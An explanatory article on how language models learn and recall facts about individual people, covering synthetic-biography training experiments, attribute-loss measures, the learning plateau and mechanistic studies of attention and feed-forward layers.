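# How language models acquire facts about particular people during training

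## What does it mean for a model to know a fact about a person, and how is it measured?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers train these networks on very large collections of writing, from which the networks acquire facts, including facts about particular people, such as a novelist's birthplace or an engineer's employer. The facts are stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these numbers are not labelled by person. It is hard to work out afterwards how a model acquired a fact about someone, because nobody can say exactly how often, or in what words, a web-sized collection of text mentioned that person. One line of research therefore trains small models from scratch on biographies of invented people.

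A single sentence about such a person is enough to introduce the machinery: "Nora Idris Whitfield was born in Lima."

### From a sentence to a prediction

The model receives this sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and that rare words and proper nouns tend to split into several. "Lima" might be one token while "Whitfield" becomes "Whit" and "field", so a full name reaches the model in pieces.

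At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Nora Idris Whitfield was born in", a model that has learned English but nothing about Nora will spread its probability over many cities, while one that has stored her birthplace will put most of it on "Lima". This is how training on word prediction alone can teach a model facts. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of a sentence that names the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Predicting the sentence's last words well requires information about Virginia Woolf.

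Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how wrong a model's prediction was during training. For a single token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "Lima" had probability 1/800, the loss is 6.68 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At probability 1/2 it is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. In each training step, an algorithm computes the loss on a batch of text, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during this process, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the same model before, during and after it acquires something. Few developers of large models publish their checkpoints. Barolo describes the OLMo 2 family as one of the few projects that release data, code and checkpoints together.

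### Inside the network

The models discussed here are transformers, the most widely used design. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets all layers exchange information.

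The model has to predict "Lima" at the position of "in". The vector there starts out as the vector for the word "in", which is the same in every sentence, so it contains no information about Nora. For the prediction to depend on her, attention heads must move information to this position from the positions of her name, since they are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions.

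A head does its work in a few steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. From the vector at "in" it computes a query, and from each position up to and including "in" it computes a key. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score per position, scales the scores, and converts them into weights that are positive and sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector for each position, and its result at position i is the weighted sum

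a(i,1)·v(1) + a(i,2)·v(2) + … + a(i,i)·v(i)

where a(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j and v(j) is the value vector there. A last matrix converts this sum into a form that the head can add to the residual stream. Suppose that the head gives "field" a weight of 0.7. Then seven-tenths of the value vector at "field" arrives at "in", whatever that vector contains. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable: the pattern settles where a head reads from, and the value vector settles what it copies. (The word "value" is unlucky here. Nora's attribute value is Lima, a piece of text. A value vector is a list of numbers inside one head.)

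A feed-forward layer follows the attention heads in each layer and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities.

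### Knowing a fact and memorising a sentence

A model that completes "Nora Idris Whitfield was born in" with "Lima" may have learned something about Nora, or only a string of words. The difference shows when the wording changes, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) center *Physics of Language Models* on it. They say a model knows a birthplace only if it can extract it flexibly, for instance to answer "Which city was she born in?" after training on a biography that never phrased it as a question. Their models could recite biographies almost perfectly and still fail such questions.

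The test is hard to run on a model trained on the internet. A correct answer about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may come from his biography or from a quiz page that contained the same question, and filtering out the exact question leaves paraphrases and translations of it in the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented people, because they control all the training text about them.

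Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adopt both the approach and the distinction. They define knowledge as the information a model has stored about its training data, abstracted from the form in which it appeared, whereas memorisation is tied to particular training instances. Their test is less demanding than asking a question. They give the model a sentence about a known person, in a wording it has never seen for that person, and check whether it produces the correct attribute value. In this work, "knows" therefore means only that the model can still produce the fact when the phrasing changes, and implies nothing about belief or understanding.

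The evidence so far is behavioural, meaning that it comes from a model's inputs and outputs, such as its answers, probabilities and losses. Mechanistic evidence comes from the model's weights, activations and attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues compare studying these to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Some mechanistic evidence is observational. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a small classifier, to predict "Lima" from the residual stream at the last token of Nora's name. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the information is present there, but not whether the model uses it. Other mechanistic evidence comes from intervention, where the researcher changes or deletes an internal component and checks whether the model still outputs "Lima". Behavioural tests can establish that a model produces Nora's birthplace in new wording, and they take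 little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint. They don't directly show where the model represents the birthplace or how it reaches the output, and two models with identical scores can differ internally.

### Building a population

Allen-Zhu and Li generated profiles of 100,000 fictional people. Each has a unique full name, randomly combined from lists of first, middle and last names, and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where the employer is based. A program inserts each attribute into a sentence template and joins the six sentences into a biography. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first sentence, with pronouns after that. Other versions add rewordings, shuffle the sentences or repeat the full name. For a more realistic set, the language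 model Llama wrote biographies from the same facts.

Zucchet and colleagues kept the idea but changed the details so they could follow learning step by step instead of examining only the finished model.

| | Original dataset (2023), basic version | Adapted dataset (2025), default version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 64,000 |
| Birthplaces | 200 US cities | 800 of the world's largest cities |
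| Universities | 300 | 200 |
| Majors | 100 | 100 |
| Employers | 263 | 500 |
| Birth dates | 200 years × 12 months × 28 days | about 200 years × 12 months × 31 days |
| Sixth attribute | city of the employer's headquarters | current location, drawn independently from the 800 cities |
| Sentence templates per attribute | 46 to 52 | 25 |
| Biographies | one per person, fixed order | a new one at each encounter, random order |
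| Full name | first sentence only | every sentence |

The most important change is that in the adapted dataset, the person's name and the attribute type always come before the attribute value. In the original, one template yields "She calls Palmdale, CA her birthplace." When the model has to predict "Palmdale", it has seen only "She calls", which doesn't indicate that a birthplace comes next. A poor prediction at that point could reflect a missing fact or an ambiguous sentence. If the name and "was born in" come first, a model with complete knowledge could predict every attribute value perfectly, so any remaining loss on those tokens measures missing knowledge. The researchers checked their templates by hand for this order. They also inserted names and values only after splitting the template into tokens, because a tokenizer can otherwise merge a value with its punctuation, turning "1990."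 into a single token that contains both the birth year and the full stop.

A separate random draw for each person assigns 20 of the 25 templates per attribute to training and holds back 5 for evaluation. Suppose "[name] first saw the light of day in [city]" is one of the five held back for Nora. The model will have seen that wording in training for about four-fifths of the population, so the wording is familiar, but it will never have seen it used for Nora. If the model correctly predicts "Lima", it cannot be repeating a sentence from training.

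The program also writes a new biography each time Nora comes up in training, picking new templates and a new order for the attributes. With 20 templates for each of six attributes and 720 possible orders, she has about 46 billion possible training biographies (author's arithmetic). In a default run she comes up about 32 times (16,000 steps with 128 biographies each, shared among 64,000 people), so an exact repeat is practically impossible. Zucchet and colleagues tested how much of this variety the model needs and found that the random order was crucial, as was at least some variety in wording.

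The model is small by current standards, a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 44 million parameters (not counting the token vectors). The researchers saved about 50 checkpoints per run, more frequently early in training.

### Attribute loss, attribute accuracy and the no-knowledge baseline

Zucchet and colleagues use biographies to test recall at 50 checkpoints, since the layout of their sentences makes each attribute value a small recall test. Asking questions would be more natural, but a model trained only on biographies has never seen a question. They would first have to fine-tune each checkpoint, that is, train it further on examples of questions and answers, and they judged that this would take too much computation.

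Attribute loss is the cross-entropy on the tokens of an attribute value, summed over those tokens and then averaged over the six attributes and all the biographies in the batch. It excludes surrounding words such as "was born in". The token losses are summed within each value so that the total equals −ln of the probability of the complete value. For example, if "Buenos Aires" is two tokens, the probability of the full name is the probability of "Buenos" times the probability of "Aires" given "Buenos", and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The loss is therefore the same quantity however many tokens the city name has, and it can be compared directly with the odds of guessing a city out of 800.

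Attribute accuracy is the share of attribute values for which the model gets every token right. A model that misses only the first token of a value scores zero for that value. The measure is deliberately strict because a model can predict some later tokens without knowing anything about the person, such as "Aires" after "Buenos". Zucchet and colleagues treat this accuracy as a stand-in for how well the model would answer questions after fine-tuning. That is reasonable given how varied their biographies are, but they did not run the question test at each checkpoint to confirm it.

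They rely mostly on the loss, because accuracy doesn't change until the right answer becomes the most probable one. Suppose that over a few hundred steps the probability of "Lima" as Nora's birthplace, the correct answer, rises from 1/800 to 1/10, while another city remains more probable. Accuracy on her birthplace stays at zero, but the loss drops from 6.68 to 2.30.

A loss of 6 or 3 means little without something to hold it against. The no-knowledge baseline supplies that. It is the best attribute loss possible for a model that knows how common each value is but nothing about any individual. Such a model has learned that a city follows "was born in" and which 800 cities occur, and it can do no better than give each of them its true frequency. When K values are equally common, each gets probability 1/K and the loss is ln K. Zucchet and colleagues define the baseline as the average of these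 logarithms over the six attributes, and the sizes of their lists give its value (author's arithmetic):

- birthplace, 800 cities: ln 800 ≈ 6.68
- current location, 800 cities: ln 800 ≈ 6.68
- university, 200: ln 200 ≈ 5.30
- major, 100: ln 100 ≈ 4.61
- employer, 500: ln 500 ≈ 6.21
- birth date, about 200 × 12 × 31 = 74,400: ln 74,400 ≈ 11.22

(6.68 + 6.68 + 5.30 + 4.61 + 6.21 + 11.22) / 6 ≈ 6.78 nats

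That loss corresponds to guessing among roughly 880 equally likely options, which would give an attribute accuracy of about 0.3 per cent.

A model whose attribute loss falls below the 6.78 baseline must have learned something about specific people, because general statistics alone cannot bring the loss that low. When the loss is at the baseline, the model's predictions do not yet depend usefully on who the sentence is about, but its weights may still be changing. In these experiments, the loss stays at the baseline for a long stretch before knowledge of individuals appears.

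Attribute loss is also an average, so it doesn't show which facts the model has learned. A model that learned every birthplace perfectly and nothing else would have an attribute loss of about 5.67, but so could a model that improved slightly on all six attributes. Birth dates account for more than a quarter of the total because there are so many possible dates.

### What the invented world leaves out

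This population is useful because its facts are independent. Knowing Nora's employer doesn't help predict her university, and knowing her name doesn't help predict Lima, so the model has to recall her attributes rather than infer them. The experimenter also controls how often each person appears and in what wording, which is impossible with web text.

In real biographies, some facts help predict others. A surname can suggest a country, and a university can suggest a city. A model could therefore beat a baseline of simple frequencies by guessing well, so beating it would not show that the model knows the individual. Allen-Zhu and Li's data had a mild form of this problem. The employer determined the city of employment, and 13.7 per cent of the companies had their headquarters in New York, so a model that always guessed New York would look somewhat informed. Zucchet and colleagues avoided the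 problem by drawing the current location independently, but this meant that where people lived in their data had nothing to do with where they worked.

The text is also tidier than web text. Every sentence contains the person's full name and exactly one fact, no two people share a name, nobody changes jobs, and no source contradicts another. The Llama-written biographies are closer to ordinary prose and, like ordinary prose, they can include unsupported details. One mentions a husband and three children who are not in the underlying facts.

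By default, the dataset also leaves out differences in fame. Each of the 64,000 people appears about equally often, whereas real training text mentions a head of state constantly and most people hardly ever. Zucchet and colleagues did make some people more frequent than others in separate experiments, but frequency is only part of how fame affects a text collection. Text about a famous person also includes interviews, rumours, translations and arguments about the facts, none of which appear in six template sentences in random order.

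## How does a trained model retrieve a fact when it reads a name?

Suppose Nora Idris Whitfield were well known and a large model trained on web text had learned her birthplace. Given "Nora Idris Whitfield was born in", the model puts most of its probability on "Lima". The usual account of how it does this has four steps. First, attention heads in the early layers gather the pieces of her name at its last token, "field". Feed-forward layers then add information about her to the residual stream at that position. Other heads carry the attribute type from the words "was born" to the final position, "in". Finally, heads in later layers read from the "field" position and bring "Lima" to the final position.

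Most of this account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each from CounterFact, a collection of facts phrased so that the next word is the answer. Some prompts concern people, and others concern companies, places or products, such as "Beats Music is owned by". The researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their findings don't cover what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

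### Cutting the connections to the final position

Geva and colleagues used a method they call attention knockout to find out where the final position, "in", gets its information. They set its attention scores for chosen positions to minus infinity before the heads turned scores into attention weights. This makes those weights exactly zero. They did this for every head in a block of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise cross in the next. Then they moved the block up through the network and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell at each step.

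Blocking the name had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where it cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, in lower layers. The final position therefore takes in the attribute type first and the information about the person later. This order held even when the name did not come first in the prompt.

Part of the 60 per cent is an artefact. GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, which in many prompts is part of the name. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the name shrank to 40 per cent, although both peaks remained. The method also blocks only direct connections. If information from "field" had already reached the position of "was" in an early layer, it could still pass from there to "in" after the knockout.

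In a further test on GPT-2, the researchers left one token of the name open and blocked the rest. The model usually still made the same prediction when the last token was open, but blocking that token typically reduced the probability of the answer by 50 to 100 per cent.

### Why a name has to come together at its last token

Information about Nora Whitfield appears at "field", the last token of her name. A position in these models can read only from itself and earlier positions, so "field" is the first place where her whole name is available. No single token identifies her, since many people are called Nora or Whitfield, and "field" also occurs in Sheffield and Butterfield.

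Take a second invented person, Daniel Idris Whitfield, who was born in Oslo. His name ends in the same tokens as Nora's. A feed-forward layer takes only the vector at one position as input. If the vector at "field" held information only about that token, the layer would add the same numbers for both people, so it could not produce Lima for Nora and Oslo for Daniel. An attention head first has to copy information from "Nora" or "Daniel" into the vector at "field".

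After that, a single unit in the feed-forward layer can respond to the combination. Suppose that "Nora", "Idris" and "Whitfield" each raise the unit's input x by 1, and that the unit outputs max(0, x − 2.5). Nora's full name gives an input of 3 and an output of 0.5, while Daniel's gives an input of 2 and an output of 0. The unit can therefore add "Lima" to the residual stream for Nora but not for Daniel. A real model would spread this over many units and several layers, but it would still have to combine the parts of the name before retrieving the fact.

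If a first name has too little influence on retrieval, a model can retrieve facts about a better-documented namesake instead of the obscure person whose full name is in the prompt. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, examined what OLMo-3-7B associates with a name under the neutral prompt "is known for". For Barry Sobel, an actor, the five strongest associations included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For Rolf Thommessen, whom their dataset also lists as an actor, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. The researchers conclude that the last few tokens of a name seem to dominate. These are individual cases, and the researchers inferred from the associations who was mistaken for whom.

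In the small biography models of Zucchet and colleagues, the first attention layer groups the name's tokens, and the last token of the name attends strongly to them. There is less evidence about this step in large models. Geva and colleagues showed that the last token of the name matters most, but they did not show which attention heads combine the name's tokens there.

### What the feed-forward layers add

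Geva and colleagues examined the vector at the last name token by converting it into token scores, as if the model had to predict the next word from that vector, and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's list at layer 25 includes "Jr", "Sr", "era" and "Clarence". By layer 35 it includes "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers". Words after the name cannot influence this vector, so the model retrieved the association with hockey without using the question that follows.

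They scored such lists against Wikipedia. For each subject, they collected paragraphs that mention it, removed common words, and computed the "attributes rate", the share of the 50 tokens that occur in the remaining text. At the last token of the name, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. When they instead averaged the vectors of the name's tokens before any layer had processed them, the rate was only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. The measure is loose because "Toronto" may count for Messier whether or not it answers a particular question about him, and because converting a mid-network vector into words gives only an approximation of what it holds.

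A deletion test showed that the feed-forward layers supply most of the associations. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the last name token lowered GPT-2's attributes rate by about 88 per cent, while zeroing ten attention layers there lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

The small effect of attention is somewhat hard to reconcile with name grouping, because one would expect losing attention to have a larger effect if the model has to fetch "Mark" before it can look up Messier. But a rare surname may be enough to identify the person by itself. The attributes rate also counts loosely related words, which a surname can bring up without identifying a particular person.

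### Bringing the answer to the final position

By the upper layers, the vector at "field" reflects much more than Nora's birthplace, but the final position needs only the birthplace. Geva and colleagues converted each layer's attention output at the final position into token scores. They counted an extraction when the top token matched the model's eventual answer.

Attention at the final position ranked the answer first in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7 per cent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 this happened in the same layers where blocking the name had done the most damage. The feed-forward layers at the final position ranked the answer first less often, for 31.3 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 and 41 per cent in GPT-J. The attention figure for GPT-2 fell from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent when the researchers blocked the final position from reading the name, and to 31.5 per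 cent when they blocked everything except the name, so extraction depends on both the name and the rest of the prompt.

The attention heads do more than copy a finished answer. At extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of roughly 50,000 tokens when read from the name's position, but first in the attention output. The earlier enrichment also matters, since giving the heads an early-layer version of the name's vectors lowered the extraction rate by up to 50 per cent.

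Some attention heads also store associations in their own weights. Multiplying a head's value matrix by its output matrix shows which tokens the head would promote when it receives a given token. One head in GPT-2 links "ito", the end of the baseball player Barry Zito's name, to "Baseball" and "pitcher". For 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose ten strongest links from one of the name's tokens included the right answer. They treat this as an approximation, because the heads actually receive processed vectors, not raw tokens. Still, the result suggests that attention may do part of the retrieval as well as the transport.

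### Several partial answers, added together

For almost a third of GPT-2's prompts, no single layer's attention output ranked the right answer first, yet the model produced it. This may be because the answer builds up from several contributions, none sufficient on its own. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports this kind of buildup mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts that cover ten kinds of fact. It also reports similar mechanisms in GPT-2, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

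The step from the residual stream to the token scores is close to linear, so researchers can calculate how much each attention head adds to the score of a token such as "basketball". They can also split that amount by position, into the part the head read from the name and the part it read from "plays the sport of".

Attention heads fall into three groups, depending on which words in the prompt supply their contribution to the right answer. Subject heads get at least ten times as much of it from the name as from the other words. They bring out the same attributes whatever the prompt asks for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still adds a good deal to the score for "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and raise many sports or many countries at once, largely regardless of the name. Mixed heads draw on both the name and the other words.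 The feed-forward layers at the final position also raise whole categories of answers, without favouring the right one.

Traces of this appear in the model's output. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", Pythia-2.8b ranks "football" first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth. Of these, only "football" is supported by both the word "sport" and Brady's name. Golf has little to do with Brady, and "quarterback" is not a sport.

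Because the softmax turns scores into probabilities through an exponential, adding scores multiplies odds, and two weak contributions can make a confident answer. Suppose that Nora majored in chemistry, that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and that every score starts at zero. Heads reading her name add 8 points to each of her six attribute values. Heads reading "majored in" add 8 points to each of 100 majors. Chemistry alone gets 16. The probabilities are then (author's arithmetic):

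| Contributions present | Probability of "chemistry" |
|---|---|
| attribute type only | 0.9% |
| name only | 4.4% |
| both | 96% |

Addition alone would fail on another of Nora's facts. In the adapted biographies, a person's birthplace and current location both come from the same list of 800 cities. If some heads promoted both of her cities and others promoted all cities, the two would tie. To choose Lima, some component has to respond to the combination of name and attribute type. Mixed heads might do this, and Chughtai and colleagues note that the attention patterns of subject heads sometimes depend on the question. They did not measure how much each mechanism contributes overall, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary. The additive account therefore corrects the idea that a single head selects only the right fact, but the model still needs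 some way to select it.

### How simple is the step from name to answer?

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one fixed linear formula per kind of fact could stand in for everything between the enriched name and the answer. With s for the vector at the last token of the name in some middle layer, and o for the vector from which the model predicts the answer, the formula is

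o ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix and b a vector, both specific to one kind of fact, such as which instrument a person plays. The researchers computed W from the model's derivatives, which describe how small changes in s change o, and averaged over eight example subjects. They trained neither W nor b. The number β corrects the scale, which the derivatives underestimate. The formula succeeds on a new subject if it gives the same first token as the full model.

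They tested the formula on 47 kinds of fact, mostly in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For 48 per cent of these kinds, the formula matched the model on most subjects. It did much worse when applied to the raw token vectors from before the first layer, which supports the claim that the early layers add the relevant information.

Hernandez and colleagues ran the formula backwards to test whether it reflects how the model reaches its answer, since a formula could predict the answer without doing so. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they calculated the change to s that would move o to the vector for "guitar", using the musician Cat Stevens as the source. They then made that change inside the model and let it continue. For many kinds of fact, such edits changed the answer about as reliably as replacing the whole name vector with the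 other person's. Editing tended to work on the kinds of fact that the formula predicted well (a correlation of 0.84).

No linear method tested scored above 6 per cent on the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. The linear methods did worst on facts whose answers are names of people or companies. For these, the model must do something more complicated than a single linear readout.

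### What newer models confirm and revise

Rohweder and colleagues found the same unevenness in OLMo-3-7B. The linear formula gave the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. They propose that a linear readout works when the attribute is already prominent in the vector at the name. To measure prominence, they read out what the model associates with each subject under the neutral prompt, which specifies no attribute, and checked how highly the model's eventual answer ranked in that readout. Across 28 kinds of fact, this ranking correlated with the formula's success at about 0.74, and the correlation was positive in all seven models they tried. When OLMo wrote freely about a person, it mentioned the father in only 11 per cent of cases. The evidence is correlational, and the correlation weakens for attributes with very few or very many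 possible values.

They also found a flaw in the scoring that Hernandez and colleagues had used, which counts only the first token of an answer. When prompted for a person's university, OLMo produced "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a formula that outputs "University" gets credit without identifying any institution. Attribute accuracy, the measure used in the biography experiments, avoids this by giving credit only when the whole answer is correct.

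The role of feed-forward layers looks less universal than it did in 2023. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They added noise to the subject's name, restored one component's original output at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had a strong effect at the last name token, as earlier work had found. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had a stronger effect than the feed-forward layers. Disabling those attention layers in a second test made little difference, which the researchers attributed to a weakness of that test. When they blocked the layers' output completely, attention again had the larger effect.

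They infer that Qwen models store facts in early attention. But early attention at the last name token is also where a model would put the name together, and Qwen models may simply depend more on that step. Restoring a component's output shows only that the component matters, which both explanations predict.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) recorded what each attention head adds to the residual stream just before the model produces the answer. They trained linear probes to predict the kind of fact from these contributions. They used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. In each trial, they trained a probe on five examples of each of five kinds of fact, then used it to classify new sentences.

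The probes were right about 90 to 91 per cent of the time when given the heads' full contributions, and about 65 per cent when given only the part that each head had read from the last token of the subject's name. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The gap between the two results fits the older account, in which the attribute type reaches the final position mostly from words outside the name. The 65 per cent is harder to interpret, because heads may read different content from a name depending on the question, or the name itself may make some questions more likely than others. For example, a bridge's name makes a question about a river more likely than one about a mother.

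Accuracy also varied widely by kind of fact. In a harder test with 16 kinds, probes using the largest Llama model's contributions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99 per cent for "constellation" but only 40 per cent for "part of". The probes did better where they could rely on a few heads than where the signal was spread over many. Popovič and Färber caution that their scores explain the probe's decisions, not the model's computation. The probes also identify only the kind of fact, so they could show that a birthplace was being moved to the final position but not that the birthplace was Lima.

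All of these experiments study models that have already been trained. They trace a route through positions and layers, from the tokens of a name to its last token, and from there to the position where the answer has to appear. Cutting a connection in GPT-J cannot show when in training that connection became useful. The route also does not establish which weights store Nora's birthplace, since "Lima" could come from the feed-forward layers at "field", from the attention heads that read from that position, or partly from both.

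## What changes during the training plateau?

Zucchet and colleagues' default training takes 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people. They ran it from five random starting points. The results varied little, and the learning curve had three phases.

An untrained model spreads its probability over all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of about 10.4 on a city name that is one token long and more on longer values (author's arithmetic). In a very short first phase, the model learns which values go with each attribute type and how common they are, and the attribute loss drops to the no-knowledge baseline of about 6.78. The loss then stays at this plateau for a long time, with attribute accuracy close to zero. In the third phase, the loss falls below the baseline as the model gradually learns which values belong to which people.

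For Nora Idris Whitfield, the probability of "Lima" after "was born in" rises early in training from almost nothing to about 1 in 800 and then levels off.

Zucchet and colleagues compare the shift from predicting common values to predicting each person's own values with a pattern that earlier research found in ordinary text. An N-gram model predicts a word from the N − 1 words before it, and as training goes on, a transformer's predictions resemble those of N-gram models with larger and larger N. In the biographies, the units are larger than words. The model first links two of them, the attribute type and the value, and later adds the name as a third.

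### Settings that leave the curve intact

The three phases appeared under every setting Zucchet and colleagues tried. They varied the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, from 0.0001 to 0.0016, and weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, from 0.01 to 1. Batches ranged from 32 to 512 biographies and populations from 4,000 to 256,000 people. Transformers with 163 million and 400 million parameters followed the same course as the default model. The length of the plateau varied, and it depended more on the data than on the size of the model. Except when they varied the population size, the researchers ran each variant from only one starting point, so these comparisons are better evidence for the general shape of the curve than for exact timing.

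They also tested Hawk, a recurrent model that carries a running summary forward from token to token instead of using attention to look back over earlier positions. Hawk still went through the three phases, so the plateau is not unique to models with attention, although any model has to get information from the name to the place where it predicts the answer. Hawk has no attention patterns to measure or replace, so the internal evidence in the rest of this section comes from transformers.

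Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found a plateau in a separate set of biographies. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on 100,000 invented people with five attributes each. Their templates are much stranger than those of Zucchet and colleagues; one, for example, conveys a person's university through the tag on a golden retriever. Accuracy stalled for a long time whether the training data contained one biography per person, five, or a number that varied from person to person. They tracked accuracy on the first token of the attribute value, which can show that learning stalled but not whether the loss had settled at the no-knowledge baseline.

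### Training with borrowed attention patterns

The flat loss could mean that nothing useful is happening inside the model, or that the model is building something that does not yet improve its predictions. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with attention patching, which trains a model while another model's checkpoint supplies its attention patterns. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a reference model in the normal way and save it at steps 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.
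2. Create a second model with the same initial weights that the reference model had at step 0.
3. Choose one of the saved checkpoints and feed both models the same biographies. At every layer, the checkpoint computes its attention patterns, and the second model uses these in place of its own.
4. Train the second model on its own prediction errors, and compare how well it learns with patterns from different checkpoints.

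The checkpoint computes new attention weights for each biography. In a biography of Nora, for example, they determine how much "in" attends to "field" in each head. The researchers blocked the error signal from flowing back through these weights, so training changed only the second model.

The second model receives only attention patterns, which determine which tokens it draws information from. Its value vectors, feed-forward layers and token vectors start out untrained, and it still has to store 384,000 attribute values (six for each of 64,000 people). If attention did not change usefully during the plateau, patterns from the beginning and end of the plateau should help about equally.

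With one exception at the start of training, the second model learned better when it used attention patterns from later checkpoints of the reference model. Most of the improvement came from changes during the reference model's plateau, and the second model had no plateau when the patterns came from a checkpoint saved after it. The reference model's loss hardly moved during its plateau, even though its attention patterns became much more useful for learning.

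This is stronger evidence than observing that attention and loss change together, because the researchers changed the attention patterns while keeping the starting weights and the task the same. It does not show which part of the patterns helped. A late checkpoint has already learned facts about the people, so its patterns could also contain some information about each of them.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model normally up to a certain step, then replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy while the rest of the model continued to learn. They also varied the starting step and the saved copy independently, combining seven starting steps with seven checkpoints. The loss often rose sharply just after the switch. Resetting the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights, using running averages of past adjustments) made this rise smaller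 but did not remove it. The results agreed with those of the main experiment.

### Why patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 do harm

The first two checkpoints after the start, at steps 500 and 1,000, were the exception. Their attention patterns were significantly worse for learning facts about people than those of an untrained model.

At that stage the average person has appeared only once or twice (author's arithmetic: 500 steps × 128 biographies = 64,000, or one per person). The model can improve its predictions most easily by learning that cities follow "was born in" and majors follow "holds a degree in". This requires the position that makes the prediction to attend to the template words. The name doesn't help much yet, and Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to it falls during this phase.

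Low attention to a name also slows learning about it. The head's output at "in" is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the correction to each value vector is multiplied by the same weight. Take Nora's sentence as seven tokens: "Nora", "Idris", "Whit", "field", "was", "born" and "in". An untrained head gives each token a weight of about 1/7, or 0.14. Suppose that after 500 steps the head gives each of the four name tokens only 0.02 and the three template words share the rest. When the model wrongly predicts Cairo, the correction that reaches "field" through this head is about a seventh of what it would have been with equal weights.

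A second model that receives these attention patterns cannot change them, so its attention favors the template words for the whole run. In normal training, attention to the name would eventually recover. Uniform attention is not tailored to any task, but it gives each name token the same weight as any other token.

### Attention to names over the course of training

In one standard run, Zucchet and colleagues also measured directly where the model's attention went, looking for two parts of the recall circuit that previous research had described in trained models. One groups the tokens of a name at its last token, and the other brings the requested attribute to the position where the model predicts the answer.

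For the second part, they measured how much attention the last layer gives to the name and to the template words at the position that predicts the first token of the attribute value. They left out later tokens, which a model can often complete without the name. For the grouping part, they measured how much attention the last token of the name gives to the other name tokens in the first layer. They averaged these figures over all heads and 512 biographies.

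Attention from the answer position to the name is low during the first phase and increases throughout the plateau. This fits the patching results, in which patterns from the period when the name gets little attention do harm, and patterns become more helpful as that attention grows. In the early layers, attention from the answer position to template words is relatively high. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' finding that the attribute type reaches the answer position before the information about the person does, though Zucchet and colleagues did not track that part of the circuit.

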